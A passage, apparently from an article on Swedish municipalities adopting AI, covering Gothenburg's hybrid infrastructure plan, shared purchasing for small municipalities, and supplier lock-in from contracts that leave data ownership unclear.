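Gothenburg has chosen a middle course. An investigation presented to its city council in February 2025 concluded that the city needs a hybrid infrastructure, with some systems in the cloud and others on equipment it runs itself. This takes more work than buying everything from one company, and a municipality of 10,000 people could hardly manage it alone. Shared purchasing may be the only realistic way for small municipalities to get both AI and some bargaining power.

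Much of the dependence comes from ordinary contracts. AI Sweden found that many municipal agreements with system suppliers leave it unclear who owns the data and how the supplier must make it available to the municipality. This long-known fault still turns up in new purchases. Convenience adds to the dependence, as it did with Copilot in University West's pilot. If a municipality adopts AI quickly under such a contract, leaving the supplier gets harder each year as more of its work and data build up in the supplier's system. It can adopt AI just as fast with much less risk if it has secured the right to take its data out and has practised doing so.
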